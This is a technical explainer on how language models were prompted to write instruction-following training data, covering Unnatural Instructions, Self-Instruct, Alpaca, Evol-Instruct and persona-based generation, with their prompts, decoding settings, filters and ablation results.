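# Generating instruction-following training data with language models, and filtering the results

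## What is instruction-following training data, and why have a model write it?

Instruction-following training data consists of written tasks paired with good responses. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into one that does what a user asks. In 2022 people produced most of this data, either writing it from scratch or adapting older research datasets. That December, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, and Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had a language model write it instead. The method was cheap and the tasks were varied, but close to half of the examples the researchers sampled and checked by hand contained an error.

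### From continuing text to following instructions

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text, by predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of writing. GPT-3, the base model in much of the early work, learned this way from internet text. OpenAI pointed out in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is a different goal from carrying out the task a user wants.

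The difference shows when someone makes a plain request. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," it continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report the same behavior in French, where a request for a story about a time-traveling frog produced three more story requests. Asked what a list was for in a piece of code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior. GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so it has the ability, but a bare request does not reliably bring it out.

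This failure is useful because a base model that continues a list of tasks with more tasks is already close to generating new ones. GPT-3 wrote the Self-Instruct data without having been trained to follow instructions.

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether this training also helps with types of task it leaves out. They rewrote 62 research datasets as instructions, grouped them into twelve types of task, and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on every type except the one being tested. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in its prompt. A version trained on the inputs and outputs without instructions did substantially worse.

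In the same experiments, tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. This does not seem to be true of small models in general. Annotators working for Ouyang and colleagues preferred the outputs of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, the smaller model had also been trained by reinforcement learning on human rankings, and the test used customers' requests instead of academic benchmarks.

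In training, the instruction and its input are joined into one prompt, and each step raises the probability of the output that follows. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues counted the training error on the output alone. The model learns to produce whatever output the example contains, right or wrong. Wrong outputs would be a serious concern if examples were the model's main source of knowledge. But OpenAI's own tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of GPT-3's original training, so OpenAI describes it as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. On that view, the examples mainly show the model what a response looks like, and an imperfect example may still help.

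### The parts of an example

Each training example has an instruction, which describes the task; an input, which is the particular material to work on; and an output, which is the response the model should learn to give. A language model wrote the example below, and Honovich and colleagues judged it correct. The instruction is shortened here.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the two statements are related as cause and effect. Write True if they are and False if they are not. |
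| Input | The tornado damaged the city. Many people were left homeless. |
| Output | True |

Keeping the input separate allows the same instruction to be used with any other pair of statements. The boundary between instruction and input is not strict. Wang and colleagues note in Self-Instruct that "write an essay about school safety" can stand alone as an instruction, or the instruction can ask for an essay on a given topic, with "school safety" as the input. They therefore allowed the input to be empty, and 35,878 of the 82,439 examples in their finished dataset have no input.

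### What people had written by 2022

Most public instruction-following data in 2022 came from datasets that researchers had built years earlier to test one language skill at a time. Wei and colleagues reused such datasets because building a large instruction dataset from scratch would take too many resources. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, such as by asking the model to write a movie review instead of judging one.

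PromptSource, a tool for writing and sharing such templates, made this a community effort. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes a template as a function that maps a row of a dataset to an input and a target in ordinary language. SNLI, for example, contains 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A single template can turn the whole dataset into examples by asking "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and converting the labels to "yes", "no" and "maybe". The guidelines required wording that a non-specialist adult could follow and encouraged five to ten differently worded templates per dataset. Other contributors reviewed each submission. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, counted 2,073 templates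 for 177 datasets, from 36 contributors at 24 institutions, and trained a model called T0 on part of the collection.

More work went into each task in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors, some of them students doing a class project. Contributors drew on existing datasets, intermediate steps of old crowdsourcing projects, and small synthetic puzzles such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has a full definition, averaging about 57 words, and examples of right and wrong answers. An automatic test checked the format of each submission, and one or two experts then reviewed it, usually in four to six rounds over several days. Afterwards, crowd workers commented on the English tasks, and one of the researchers revised the definitions.

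OpenAI took a different approach for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, many of which came from customers trying out earlier models. For the supervised stage, the contractors also wrote 11,295 of the training prompts, while 1,430 came from customers, so the usual description of the dataset as user prompts with paid answers is only partly accurate for that stage. The contractors had to write prompts for the first instruction-following model because people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which did not follow them. Once that model was available, OpenAI could collect real instructions from customers.

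### The limits of the human data

Cost limits human annotation. Honovich and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per example, not including the cost of designing the task. OpenAI's approach also needed a live product with users, and the company kept the resulting data private.

The public datasets were also lopsided, because academic tasks tend to be ones that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, those categories made up about 18%, against about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The mismatch measurably hurt models trained on the public datasets. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, then compared each with a copy trained on about 13,000 prompts with the contractors' responses.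 Judges preferred the FLAN version in 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version in 26.8%, where 50% would be a tie. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, which favors OpenAI's data, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap, given that the FLAN and T0 datasets were far larger.

Human-written data also reflects its writers' habits. To build SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It still picked the right label for 67% of the test set, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Workers tended to use "nobody" or "no" in false sentences, add a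 purpose in possible ones, and choose vaguer nouns in true ones. Some of this probably came from the guidelines, whose sample true sentence for two dogs running through a field mentioned "animals outdoors". Both words became markers of true sentences across the dataset.

Honovich and colleagues use this finding to argue that crowd workers would struggle to invent varied instructions. The evidence is indirect, since it concerns one narrow writing job, and the contributors to PromptSource and Super-NaturalInstructions were mostly researchers and students rather than crowd workers. But a template that rewrites SNLI as instructions keeps the shortcuts. Sample tasks could also influence a language model that writes new tasks, much as the guideline influenced the crowd workers, because the model works from only a handful of them.

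### Terms for data that a model writes

The model that writes the training data is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. They can be the same model, as in Self-Instruct, where GPT-3 filled both roles. In Unnatural Instructions, the generator was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions, and the student was a smaller model with 11 billion parameters.

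The generator's prompt contains a few existing tasks, called seed examples, as a pattern to continue. The fixed text around them, such as the numbered headings and the labels "Instruction:" and "Input:", is the meta-prompt. This template for producing training data is unrelated to "meta-prompting", a technique for coordinating models to answer a user's hard questions. In *Meta-Prompting* (2024), one language model, the conductor, breaks a problem up, writes instructions for several "expert" models, and combines what they return. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) presents a later system of this kind, in which reinforcement learning trains a model to delegate the subtasks.

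The generated text depends on how the model chooses its words as well as on the prompt. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 changes the three values to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the draw more predictable. A temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

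Nucleus sampling, or top-*p*, removes the unlikely tokens altogether. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen value *p*, then rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With *p* at 0.8, the third candidate disappears and the other two have odds of two to one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method because always looking for the most likely text gives bland or repetitive prose, while sampling from the full range lets in too many tokens from the unreliable low-probability tail.

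How random the decoding should be depends on the task. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) recommends deterministic methods where the task tightly constrains the answer, as in translation, and random ones where it calls for creativity. Writing a training example involves both kinds of task. For Unnatural Instructions, Honovich and colleagues therefore sampled the instructions and inputs with *p* at 0.99, which excludes only the least likely tokens, and used greedy decoding for the outputs. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues sampled instructions less randomly, at a temperature of 0.7 with *p* at 0.5, and set the temperature to zero for inputs and outputs.

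These choices affect the data's consistency and diversity. Consistency is the degree to which an example's instruction, input and output fit together and the output is correct. The tornado example would be inconsistent if its output were False or its input were a muffin recipe. Diversity is how much the examples in a dataset differ in task, content and wording, so it cannot be judged from one example. Similarly, Gururangan and colleagues stress that the shortcuts in SNLI do not make any single sentence pair wrong.

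Consistency is easy to confuse with answer agreement, which is how often a model gives the same answer when it attempts the same task repeatedly. Many papers call this "self-consistency". If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in ten out of ten attempts, its answer agreement is perfect, but an example with that output is still wrong. Answer agreement is informative only when the attempts involve some randomness, because greedy decoding produces the same answer every time.

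Agreement is a tempting substitute for correctness because checking correctness takes a person, and people check examples far more slowly than a model can generate them. Super-NaturalInstructions could spend days reviewing each task because a task covered about 3,100 examples on average, most of them with answers from existing sources. Generated data has too few examples per task for this. Self-Instruct has fewer than two per instruction, so a reviewer would have to understand a new task before judging nearly every answer. Honovich and colleagues checked 200 of the 68,478 examples in the core of Unnatural Instructions. Checking all of them at one minute each would take a full-time reader more than six months.

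## How does a meta-prompt get a model to write new tasks?

A meta-prompt presents the seed examples as an unfinished list, and the model writes a new task by continuing the list. Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct both work this way. They differ mainly in where the variety in the data comes from and how much human work had already gone into the model that generates the data.

### Three examples and an empty fourth

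For Unnatural Instructions, Honovich and colleagues gave the generator three numbered seed examples followed by the heading for a fourth. This is one of their prompts, with the text inside the fields shortened:

```
Example 1
Instruction: Answer a science question by choosing one of four options. [...]
Input: Which part of a bicycle BEST moves in a circle? [...]
Constraints: The output should be A, B, C or D.
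```

Example 2
Instruction: Turn a negative review into a positive one with few changes. [...]
Input: we stood there in shock [...]
Constraints: None.

Example 3
Instruction: Decide whether two lines of a conversation follow each other. [...]
Input: [two lines about when and where to meet]
Constraints: The output should be True or False.

Example 4
```

The prompt contains three tasks in the same layout, so the most likely text under "Example 4" is another instruction, input and constraints line, even without an explicit request for a new task. The three tasks have little in common, so repeating one of them would probably break the pattern too. Given this prompt, text-davinci-002 wrote an instruction to read a profile of someone and think of interesting questions to ask them. The input was a profile of Yvonne, who has played the violin since she was four and whose favorite composer is Bach,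 and the constraints line was "None".

The constraints field lists the answers a task allows, such as the letters A to D, or contains "None" if the task is open-ended. In the seed examples, the field only repeats limits that the instruction already gives. The researchers added the field to keep the generator's answers in the right format and removed it after generation.

The seed examples show the generator what a task looks like but contain no outputs, so it is given no human-written answers. It produces the output in a second step, from a prompt that has no seed examples and contains only the new instruction, the input and any constraints, followed by the word "Output:". For the tornado task, which asks whether two statements are related as cause and effect, the most probable continuation was "True".

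The researchers ran the same few prompts thousands of times, so the first step had to involve randomness. They sampled everything in that step with *p* set to 0.99 and used greedy decoding only for the output.

The whole dataset grew from 15 examples, divided into five seed sets of three. The examples include putting a jumbled story in order, sorting restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and working out how many seashells Joan gave to Sam. Honovich and colleagues estimate that a person could write 15 such examples in about an hour, but they took theirs from Super-NaturalInstructions, where contributors and reviewers had spent much longer on each task definition.

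Simple filters removed malformed and duplicate entries, leaving 68,478 examples, or about 13,700 per seed set. At OpenAI's December 2022 prices, each example cost about two cents, or roughly $1,400 for this core dataset.

### Rewording the instructions

Instructions in the core dataset sound like the seed examples. Many begin with "You are given" or "In this task", phrases that are common in research datasets but rare in people's requests for help. Honovich and colleagues therefore had a language model reword them. The prompt showed two instructions, each with a looser alternative, followed by the instruction to reword. In one pair, a plain request to summarize an article became a short story that began "My college roommate asked me what this article means".

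The rewording had to include the placeholder "{INPUT}" where the input would go, so the input could appear in the middle of a sentence instead of in its own field. For example, the model turned an instruction to label recipes as savory or sweet into "Given the following recipe, {INPUT}, is the dish savory or sweet?", followed by the two permitted answers.

The researchers collected two rewordings per example. When the model copied the original, repeated itself or left out the placeholder, they sampled again, stopping after five failures. More than 97.5% of the instructions ended up with two different valid rewordings.

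With two rewordings each, the 68,478 core examples would give at most 205,434 examples in total. The full dataset has 240,670 because some core examples share an instruction but have different inputs, and each rewording of a shared instruction can be paired with all of those inputs without generating more text.

Rewording adds new phrasing but no new inputs or outputs, so if a core example's output is wrong, its rewordings have the same wrong output.

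### A growing pool of tasks

Self-Instruct started with more human writing. Wang and colleagues, along with their labmates, wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one finished example, without consulting existing datasets. They aimed for varied and interesting uses of a language model, and 150 of the tasks are not classification. They chose the seeds deliberately because they expected a model prompted with coding tasks to write more coding tasks.

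The first prompt shows instructions only:

```
Come up with a series of tasks:

Task 1: [an existing instruction]
[...]
Task 8: [an existing instruction]
Task 9:
```

GPT-3 continued until it stopped on its own, reached a length limit or began "Task 16", so one request produced up to seven new instructions. New instructions that were not too similar to existing ones joined the pool of tasks, and later prompts could use them as examples.

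To promote diversity, Wang and colleagues included two GPT-3-generated instructions in each prompt alongside six written by people. The fixed ratio also limits how far the process can drift from the human tasks. Without it, the examples would soon have been mainly GPT-3's own instructions, which can be flawed. By the end, the pool held 52,445 generated instructions and only 175 human ones, so eight drawn at random would almost never have included a human one.

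The changing prompts help explain why Self-Instruct could sample its instructions less randomly than Unnatural Instructions. There are about 37 billion ways to choose six tasks out of 175, so nearly every Self-Instruct prompt was new. Self-Instruct also used a presence penalty, which makes words that have already appeared less likely to appear again. Unnatural Instructions had only five prompts, so nearly all of its variety had to come from the sampling.

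### From an instruction to a finished example

Once GPT-3 had written an instruction, Self-Instruct needed an input and an output to go with it. The published version of the paper by Wang and colleagues follows one task through the process:

| Step | What the prompt contains | What GPT-3 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Write an instruction | Eight existing instructions and an empty slot | Give me a quote from a famous person on this topic. |
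| Decide the type of task | 31 instructions marked as classification or not, then the new one | No |
| Write the input | Finished examples of other tasks, then the new instruction | Topic: The importance of being honest. |
| Write the output | The same prompt, continued | "Honesty is the first chapter in the book of wisdom." - Thomas Jefferson |

The second step checks whether each new instruction is a classification task, because those tasks need different treatment. Wang and colleagues count a task as classification if it has a small, limited set of possible answers. The prompt shows 12 seed instructions for classification tasks and 19 for other tasks, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and GPT-3 fills in the answer for the new instruction. The distinction is not always clear. One of the instructions marked "Yes" asks for the oldest person in a list, where the possible answers depend on the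 list.

GPT-3 labeled the request for a quotation as a non-classification task, so it wrote the input before the output. The prompt for this input-first order shows several finished tasks, including sorting a list of numbers and turning down a job offer by email. The prompt also lets the model go straight to the output if a task needs no input, as with the job offer email, whose instruction is already complete.

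The last two steps happen in a single response, whereas Unnatural Instructions handles the output separately. The temperature was zero for both the input and the output, so running the same instruction through the same prompt again would have produced nothing new. Wang and colleagues note that they have so few examples per instruction because their prompts are fixed.

### Choosing the answer first

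Input-first generation works badly for classification. When Wang and colleagues used it for grammar error detection, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, as expected of a model trained mostly on grammatical text. Almost every example would then be labeled "correct", and a student model could learn to give that answer regardless of the sentence.

For classification tasks, the model reverses the order, which is called output-first generation. It writes a possible label, then an input to match it, and does the same for the other labels. For a task about whether a text is for or against abortion, GPT-3 wrote the label "Pro-abortion" and then a sentence supporting a woman's right to choose. With one input per label, the examples for a task should be roughly balanced.

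A later experiment shows how large the bias can be. For *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024), researchers had a model read a piece of evidence and write a true or false claim about it. When the model chose which kind to write, about 90% of its claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the real datasets. The researchers corrected this by naming the label in the prompt and showing only examples with that label. They could match the real proportions because they had the real datasets, but a task that a model has just invented has no known proportion to match, so an equal number of each label is a reasonable default.

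*Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) recommends choosing the label before the model writes the example. This avoids having to extract labels from the model's text, keeps the model from inventing new ones, and gives control over the mix of labels. But the paper warns that examples written this way can be too easy, because a model that knows the answer in advance can reveal it in the wording. When a model had to write yes-or-no questions whose answer was "false", it tended to use words such as "only". Having a model rephrase the questions without seeing the answers improved the results.

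The crowd workers who built SNLI also knew the label before they wrote the sentence, and they left similar clues. Output-first generation therefore improves the balance of labels but may introduce such shortcuts. It did not fully balance the labels in Self-Instruct, and Wang and colleagues list this among the remaining difficulties.

The finished dataset has 52,445 instructions, of which 11,584 are classification tasks. It has 82,439 examples, each an input with its output, which Wang and colleagues call "instances". Generating the dataset cost about $600.

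Classification tasks made up 14% of the seeds and 22% of the generated instructions. GPT-3 may have produced them disproportionately often, or the second step may have labeled too many borderline tasks as classification.

During training, Self-Instruct varies the format around each example but doesn't reword the instruction itself. It includes or leaves out labels such as "Task:" and "Input:" and changes the number of line breaks, which takes less work than rewording.

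### How much human work was already in the generator

Unnatural Instructions used 15 seed examples and Self-Instruct used 175, but these counts leave out any human labor that went into training the generators. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, which generated the Unnatural Instructions data, on responses written by people and on model responses that human raters had scored 7 out of 7, according to the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The phrase "(almost) no human labor" in the Unnatural Instructions paper's title is accurate for the new dataset, but a good deal of labor had already gone into the model that wrote it.

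Wang and colleagues argue that Unnatural Instructions passes on knowledge from a model that already follows instructions, while Self-Instruct uses only a base model. Self-Instruct is thus stronger evidence that a model can generate instruction data without earlier instruction tuning. The difference matters less to a developer who already has access to a tuned model.

Prompting a base model took more work. Self-Instruct needed four templates, most of them full of examples, whereas text-davinci-002 wrote its answers without any examples. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in newer models. Base models often need fragile, carefully chosen prompts and examples, while instruction-tuned models follow directions better but give less varied results.

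### Testing the parts of the template

Honovich and colleagues tested their design by changing one part at a time. For each version, they trained the 11-billion-parameter student on 2,000 generated examples and scored it on ten examples from each of 100 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. The score is ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference answer by finding the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The researchers report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

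| Part | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Minimal | 47.5 ± 0.6 |
| | Numbered | 48.7 ± 0.3 |
| | Verbose | 46.9 ± 0.3 |
| Seed set | Set 1 | 46.9 ± 0.3 |
| | Set 2 | 46.1 ± 0.3 |
| | Set 3 | 46.8 ± 0.4 |
| | Set 4 | 41.9 ± 1.0 |
| | Set 5 | 46.0 ± 0.2 |
| | Equal mix of all five | 46.1 ± 0.3 |
| Constraints field | In both steps | 46.9 ± 0.3 |
| | Left out when writing outputs | 43.9 ± 0.7 |
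| | Left out entirely | 41.7 ± 0.2 |
| Generator | text-davinci-002 for everything | 48.7 ± 0.3 |
| | GPT-3 for inputs, text-davinci-002 for outputs | 44.2 ± 0.7 |
| | GPT-3 for everything | 4.1 ± 0.1 |

In the generator rows, "inputs" includes the instructions. The real dataset used the numbered wording, but the tests of seed sets and constraints used the verbose one, so their baseline is 46.9. Scores are therefore comparable only within each part of the table.

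The benchmark favors data that closely imitates the seed examples, because the seeds came from the same collection as the test tasks. In the researchers' own results with the full dataset, adding the reworded instructions lowered the student's score on the test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions from 51.9 to 49.3, but raised it from 42.0 to 50.7 on LMentry, a benchmark of elementary language tasks. A change that lowers the score in the table by two or three points could easily raise it on another benchmark.

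The test also used only 2,000 examples, about 3% of the core dataset, and the student went through them about 12 times. This is probably enough to show whether the format is useful, but not whether a template starts to produce repetitive examples after 50,000. The ± values come from three runs, which probably repeated only the training. If so, they don't include how much the results would vary if the generator wrote a different set of 2,000 examples.

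The minimal template has only the field labels, and the numbered one adds the headings "Example 1" to "Example 4". The verbose one doesn't number the examples. It opens with a sentence describing them and ends with the command "Write instructions and inputs for other textual tasks."

The verbose template had the lowest score, even though it gives a clear instruction and the model was trained to follow instructions. Honovich and colleagues suggest that the final command interrupts the pattern and looks unlike the text that the model first learned from. Self-Instruct's template puts its command at the top and ends with an empty "Task 9:" that continues the list.

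This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The minimal and verbose templates differ by only 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. The numbered template scores 1.8 points higher than the verbose one, which is a clearer difference but still small enough that a different benchmark might reverse it.

**Seed examples.** Four of the five sets scored within a point of each other. Set 4 scored about four points lower than the next worst, probably, according to the researchers, because two of its three seed examples have no constraints, while every other set has at most one. The generator continued the pattern, and 1,376 of the 2,000 new examples (69%) had no constraints, compared with between 28 and 880 for the other sets. The 28 probably came from set 2, the only one in which all three seed examples have constraints.

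So the seeds affect what kinds of tasks the model writes, and the proportions are roughly the same in both. It is less clear whether set 4 produced worse data. Wang and colleagues describe the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions as skewed toward classification, so a dataset with few fixed-answer tasks would be poor preparation for this test. The same data might suit a student model that mostly writes emails and stories.

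Recent work also finds that the choice of seeds matters, but not always. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) finds that generated data still partly reflects the properties of its seeds, and that choosing seeds to suit the student makes training more efficient. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) used a much newer instruction-tuned model, Llama 3 70B, to write new instructions from examples of real user questions. It compared two ways of choosing the examples, one of which picked a random question and its closest neighbors, and the resulting datasets performed about equally well. These findings are compatible, because a different choice of seeds should matter most when it changes something the model will copy, such as how many tasks have fixed answers.

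Mixing the five seed sets gave no advantage over using the best one alone. This is unsurprising at this scale, because a single prompt can probably produce 2,000 different tasks. Any benefit from using several sets would show up in a larger dataset.

Leaving the constraints field out of the prompt for outputs lowered the student's ROUGE-L score by 3 points, even though the instructions often gave the same information. Repeating the permitted answers just before "Output:" seems to have made the generator more likely to use one of them. ROUGE-L gives a score of zero if the reference answer is "True" and the student answers "Yes", so a student trained on loosely formatted outputs loses points even when its answers have the right meaning.

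Removing the field from the first step as well lowered the score by another 2.2 points. The outputs had already lost their constraints, so this drop must come from the instructions and inputs. The generator may have written fewer tasks with permitted answers because the template no longer had a line for them. The final score of 41.7 is close to that of set 4, which did have fewer such tasks, but the researchers give no count for this version.

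When GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and text-davinci-002 still wrote the outputs, the score fell by 4.5 points. Honovich and colleagues describe this drop as well within the range of their other tests and conclude that a base model can write informative and varied instructions. The conclusion seems right, but the comparison makes the drop look more ordinary than it was, since only the worst seed set and the removal of the constraints field lowered the score about as much.

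*BARE* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. A base model drafts varied examples, and an instruction-tuned model then improves each one while keeping its basic idea. The method uses a base model mainly for diversity, a benefit that a test with 2,000 examples is poorly suited to detecting.

When GPT-3 also wrote the outputs, the student scored 4.1 on the benchmark's test tasks. An untrained copy of the student scores 24.3, so this training made it much worse. When the researchers read GPT-3's outputs, they found that many began with the correct answer and then went on into repetition or unrelated text, which the student learned to do too.

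ROUGE-L gives a very low score to a short correct answer followed by a lot of extra text. In its usual form, the score combines the share of the reference that the answer contains with the share of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is "True" and the student writes "True" followed by 49 other words, the answer contains the whole reference, but only one word in 50 matches, so the score is about 4 out of 100. A student can therefore have a very low average even when many of its answers start correctly.

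Self-Instruct shows that base GPT-3 can write usable outputs. GPT-3 wrote all the outputs in that dataset, and after training on them, its score on Super-NaturalInstructions rose from 6.8 to 39.9. The difference probably lies in the prompts. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 a single task and the word "Output:", with nothing to show how long an answer should be. The Self-Instruct prompt contained several finished examples, each beginning with "Task:". After completing an answer, GPT-3 could continue the list by writing "Task:" again, and the researchers had set the program to stop at that word.

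## How have later methods changed the prompt?

The prompts in both Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct contained little besides a few existing tasks. The new tasks therefore tended to resemble these seeds, and the generator had to answer them using only what it had learned in training. Later methods mostly change what the generator starts from. Some keep the seeds and give a stronger model more explicit directions, while others replace the seeds with a finished instruction, a description of a person, a web document or nothing.

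### Seeds and a list of requirements

Alpaca, which a group at Stanford released in March 2023, stays closest to Self-Instruct. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca*, reused the 175 seed tasks but replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions. They could simply tell this model what they wanted, so one prompt did the work of Self-Instruct's four. In condensed form, it reads:

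```
Come up with 20 diverse task instructions. [...]
Requirements:
1. Try not to repeat the verb.
2. Vary the language, such as by mixing questions and commands.
3. Vary the type of task (open-ended writing, classification, editing).
2. A language model must be able to do it. No pictures, sound or alarms.
3. Write in English.
4. Use 1 or 2 sentences per instruction.
5. Give a realistic input, ideally of 100 words at most.
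6. Leave the input empty if the task needs none.
7. Keep the output under 100 words.
List of 20 tasks:
[seed examples]
```

The numbering error after the third item is in the original. The rule about pictures and alarms excludes tasks that a text-only student model could never do. Nothing in particular stops a base model from generating such tasks when it continues a list.

Stanford lists the other changes in the notes to its code. The generator wrote tasks in batches of 20, with one example per instruction instead of two or three. The researchers also stopped treating classification tasks separately, which removed output-first generation, the method Self-Instruct used to counter lopsided labels. Stanford gives no figures on label balance, so it is hard to know what harm this did.

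Stanford's method produced 52,000 examples, about 40% of them with an input, for less than $500. Stanford describes this as much cheaper than Self-Instruct, but Self-Instruct's 82,439 examples cost about $600, so Self-Instruct may have been cheaper per example. The clearer advantage of Stanford's method was its simplicity, since other researchers could easily reuse a single prompt.

Taori and colleagues trained Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on the data to make Alpaca. Five of them then compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, which had generated the data, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small, covered only single requests, and used the model's creators as judges. Alpaca also stated falsehoods more often than text-davinci-003, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Its answers were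 shorter than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attribute to the style of text-davinci-003. The 100-word limit in their prompt probably contributed.

Other researchers copied the prompt widely. *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* (2023) reprints it as a "meta prompt", and *Genetic Instruct* (2024) adapts it to programming tasks. *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) still uses it almost word for word, including the numbering slip. The format also works for newer kinds of task, such as short jobs for an agent that operates a computer. For these, *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) gives the generator screenshots and a similar list of rules, including a ban on lightly paraphrasing earlier instructions. CoT-Self-Instruct (2025) keeps the seeds but has the generator reason before it writes a task.

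### An existing instruction to make harder

A model that continues a list of easy tasks will mostly write more easy tasks. Evol-Instruct, the method introduced in *WizardLM* (2023), instead gives the generator one finished instruction and has it write a harder version. This is a condensed form of the prompt for adding a constraint:

```
Rewrite the given prompt to make it a bit harder for AI systems.
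People must still be able to understand and answer it.
Keep any tables, code or input.
Method: add one more constraint or requirement.
Add only 10 to 20 words.
Given prompt: [an instruction]
Rewritten prompt:
```

Four other operations also raise the difficulty, by deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding complicated input such as a block of XML data. The sixth operation, meant to add diversity, produces a new instruction in the same domain, about as long and as difficult as the old one but on a rarer subject.

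The researchers wanted difficulty to rise gradually, because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to make the student worse at everything else. They therefore wrote "a bit harder" in the prompt and limited the number of added words. An instruction could still become quite complicated over four rounds of rewriting. In each round, a program picked one of the six operations at random, so about five in six rewrites aimed for a harder task and the rest for a different one.

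ChatGPT did the rewriting and also answered the new instructions. Some rewrites failed, and the researchers rejected a rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judged that it added nothing to the original.
- The response contained "sorry" and was under 80 words, which usually meant that the model could not cope with the task.
- The response consisted only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new instruction had copied phrases from the template, such as "given prompt".

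When a rewrite failed the checks, the old instruction went back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. Starting from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, the process produced 250,000. Four rounds without failures would have given about 260,000, including the originals, so the checks seem to have rejected only around 5% of rewrites. None of the checks tests whether the answer is right, which is a notable gap in a method designed to produce questions that are harder for ChatGPT.

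To test the data, the researchers trained LLaMA 7B on a sample of 70,000 examples and called the result WizardLM. Ten annotators ranked its answers to 218 instructions against those of other models. WizardLM beat Vicuna by 12.4 percentage points. Vicuna has the same base model but was trained on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. ChatGPT beat WizardLM overall, by 40.8% to 28.0%, but WizardLM won on the hardest instructions, by 42.9% to 35.0%. That is surprising, because WizardLM was trained on ChatGPT's output. The hardest instructions were only part of a small test set, though, so the result could easily be due to chance.

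A later test with a newer model did not find the same advantage for Evol-Instruct data over shared conversations. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on each kind of data and had a GPT model compare its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama won 8.5% of comparisons after training on Evol-Instruct data and 9.7% after training on shared conversations.

### A persona, or a keyword and a level

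Most Evol-Instruct rewrites stay on the topic of the original instruction, so the starting set still largely determines what the data covers. One way to get further from it is to add a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, to each prompt. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, extracted a billion of these automatically from web data and called the collection Persona Hub. A simple prompt of this kind might be:

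```
Write a math problem that this person might need to solve:
[a nurse who plans the night shifts on a children's ward]
```

Changing the persona in a prompt from a nurse to a beekeeper should change the problem the model writes, even if the rest of the prompt stays the same. Unnatural Instructions had only five prompts, whereas a billion personas allow a billion prompts for each kind of request. Ge and colleagues used personas to generate math and logic problems, user requests, informative texts, game characters and software tools.

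According to a summary of *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation*, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.07 million math problems generated using personas scored 64.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, matching a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. The score shows that the data was useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the personas, since a million math problems from the same generator without personas might also have helped a lot. Few developers have the full collection of personas. The public file contains 200,000, according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026).

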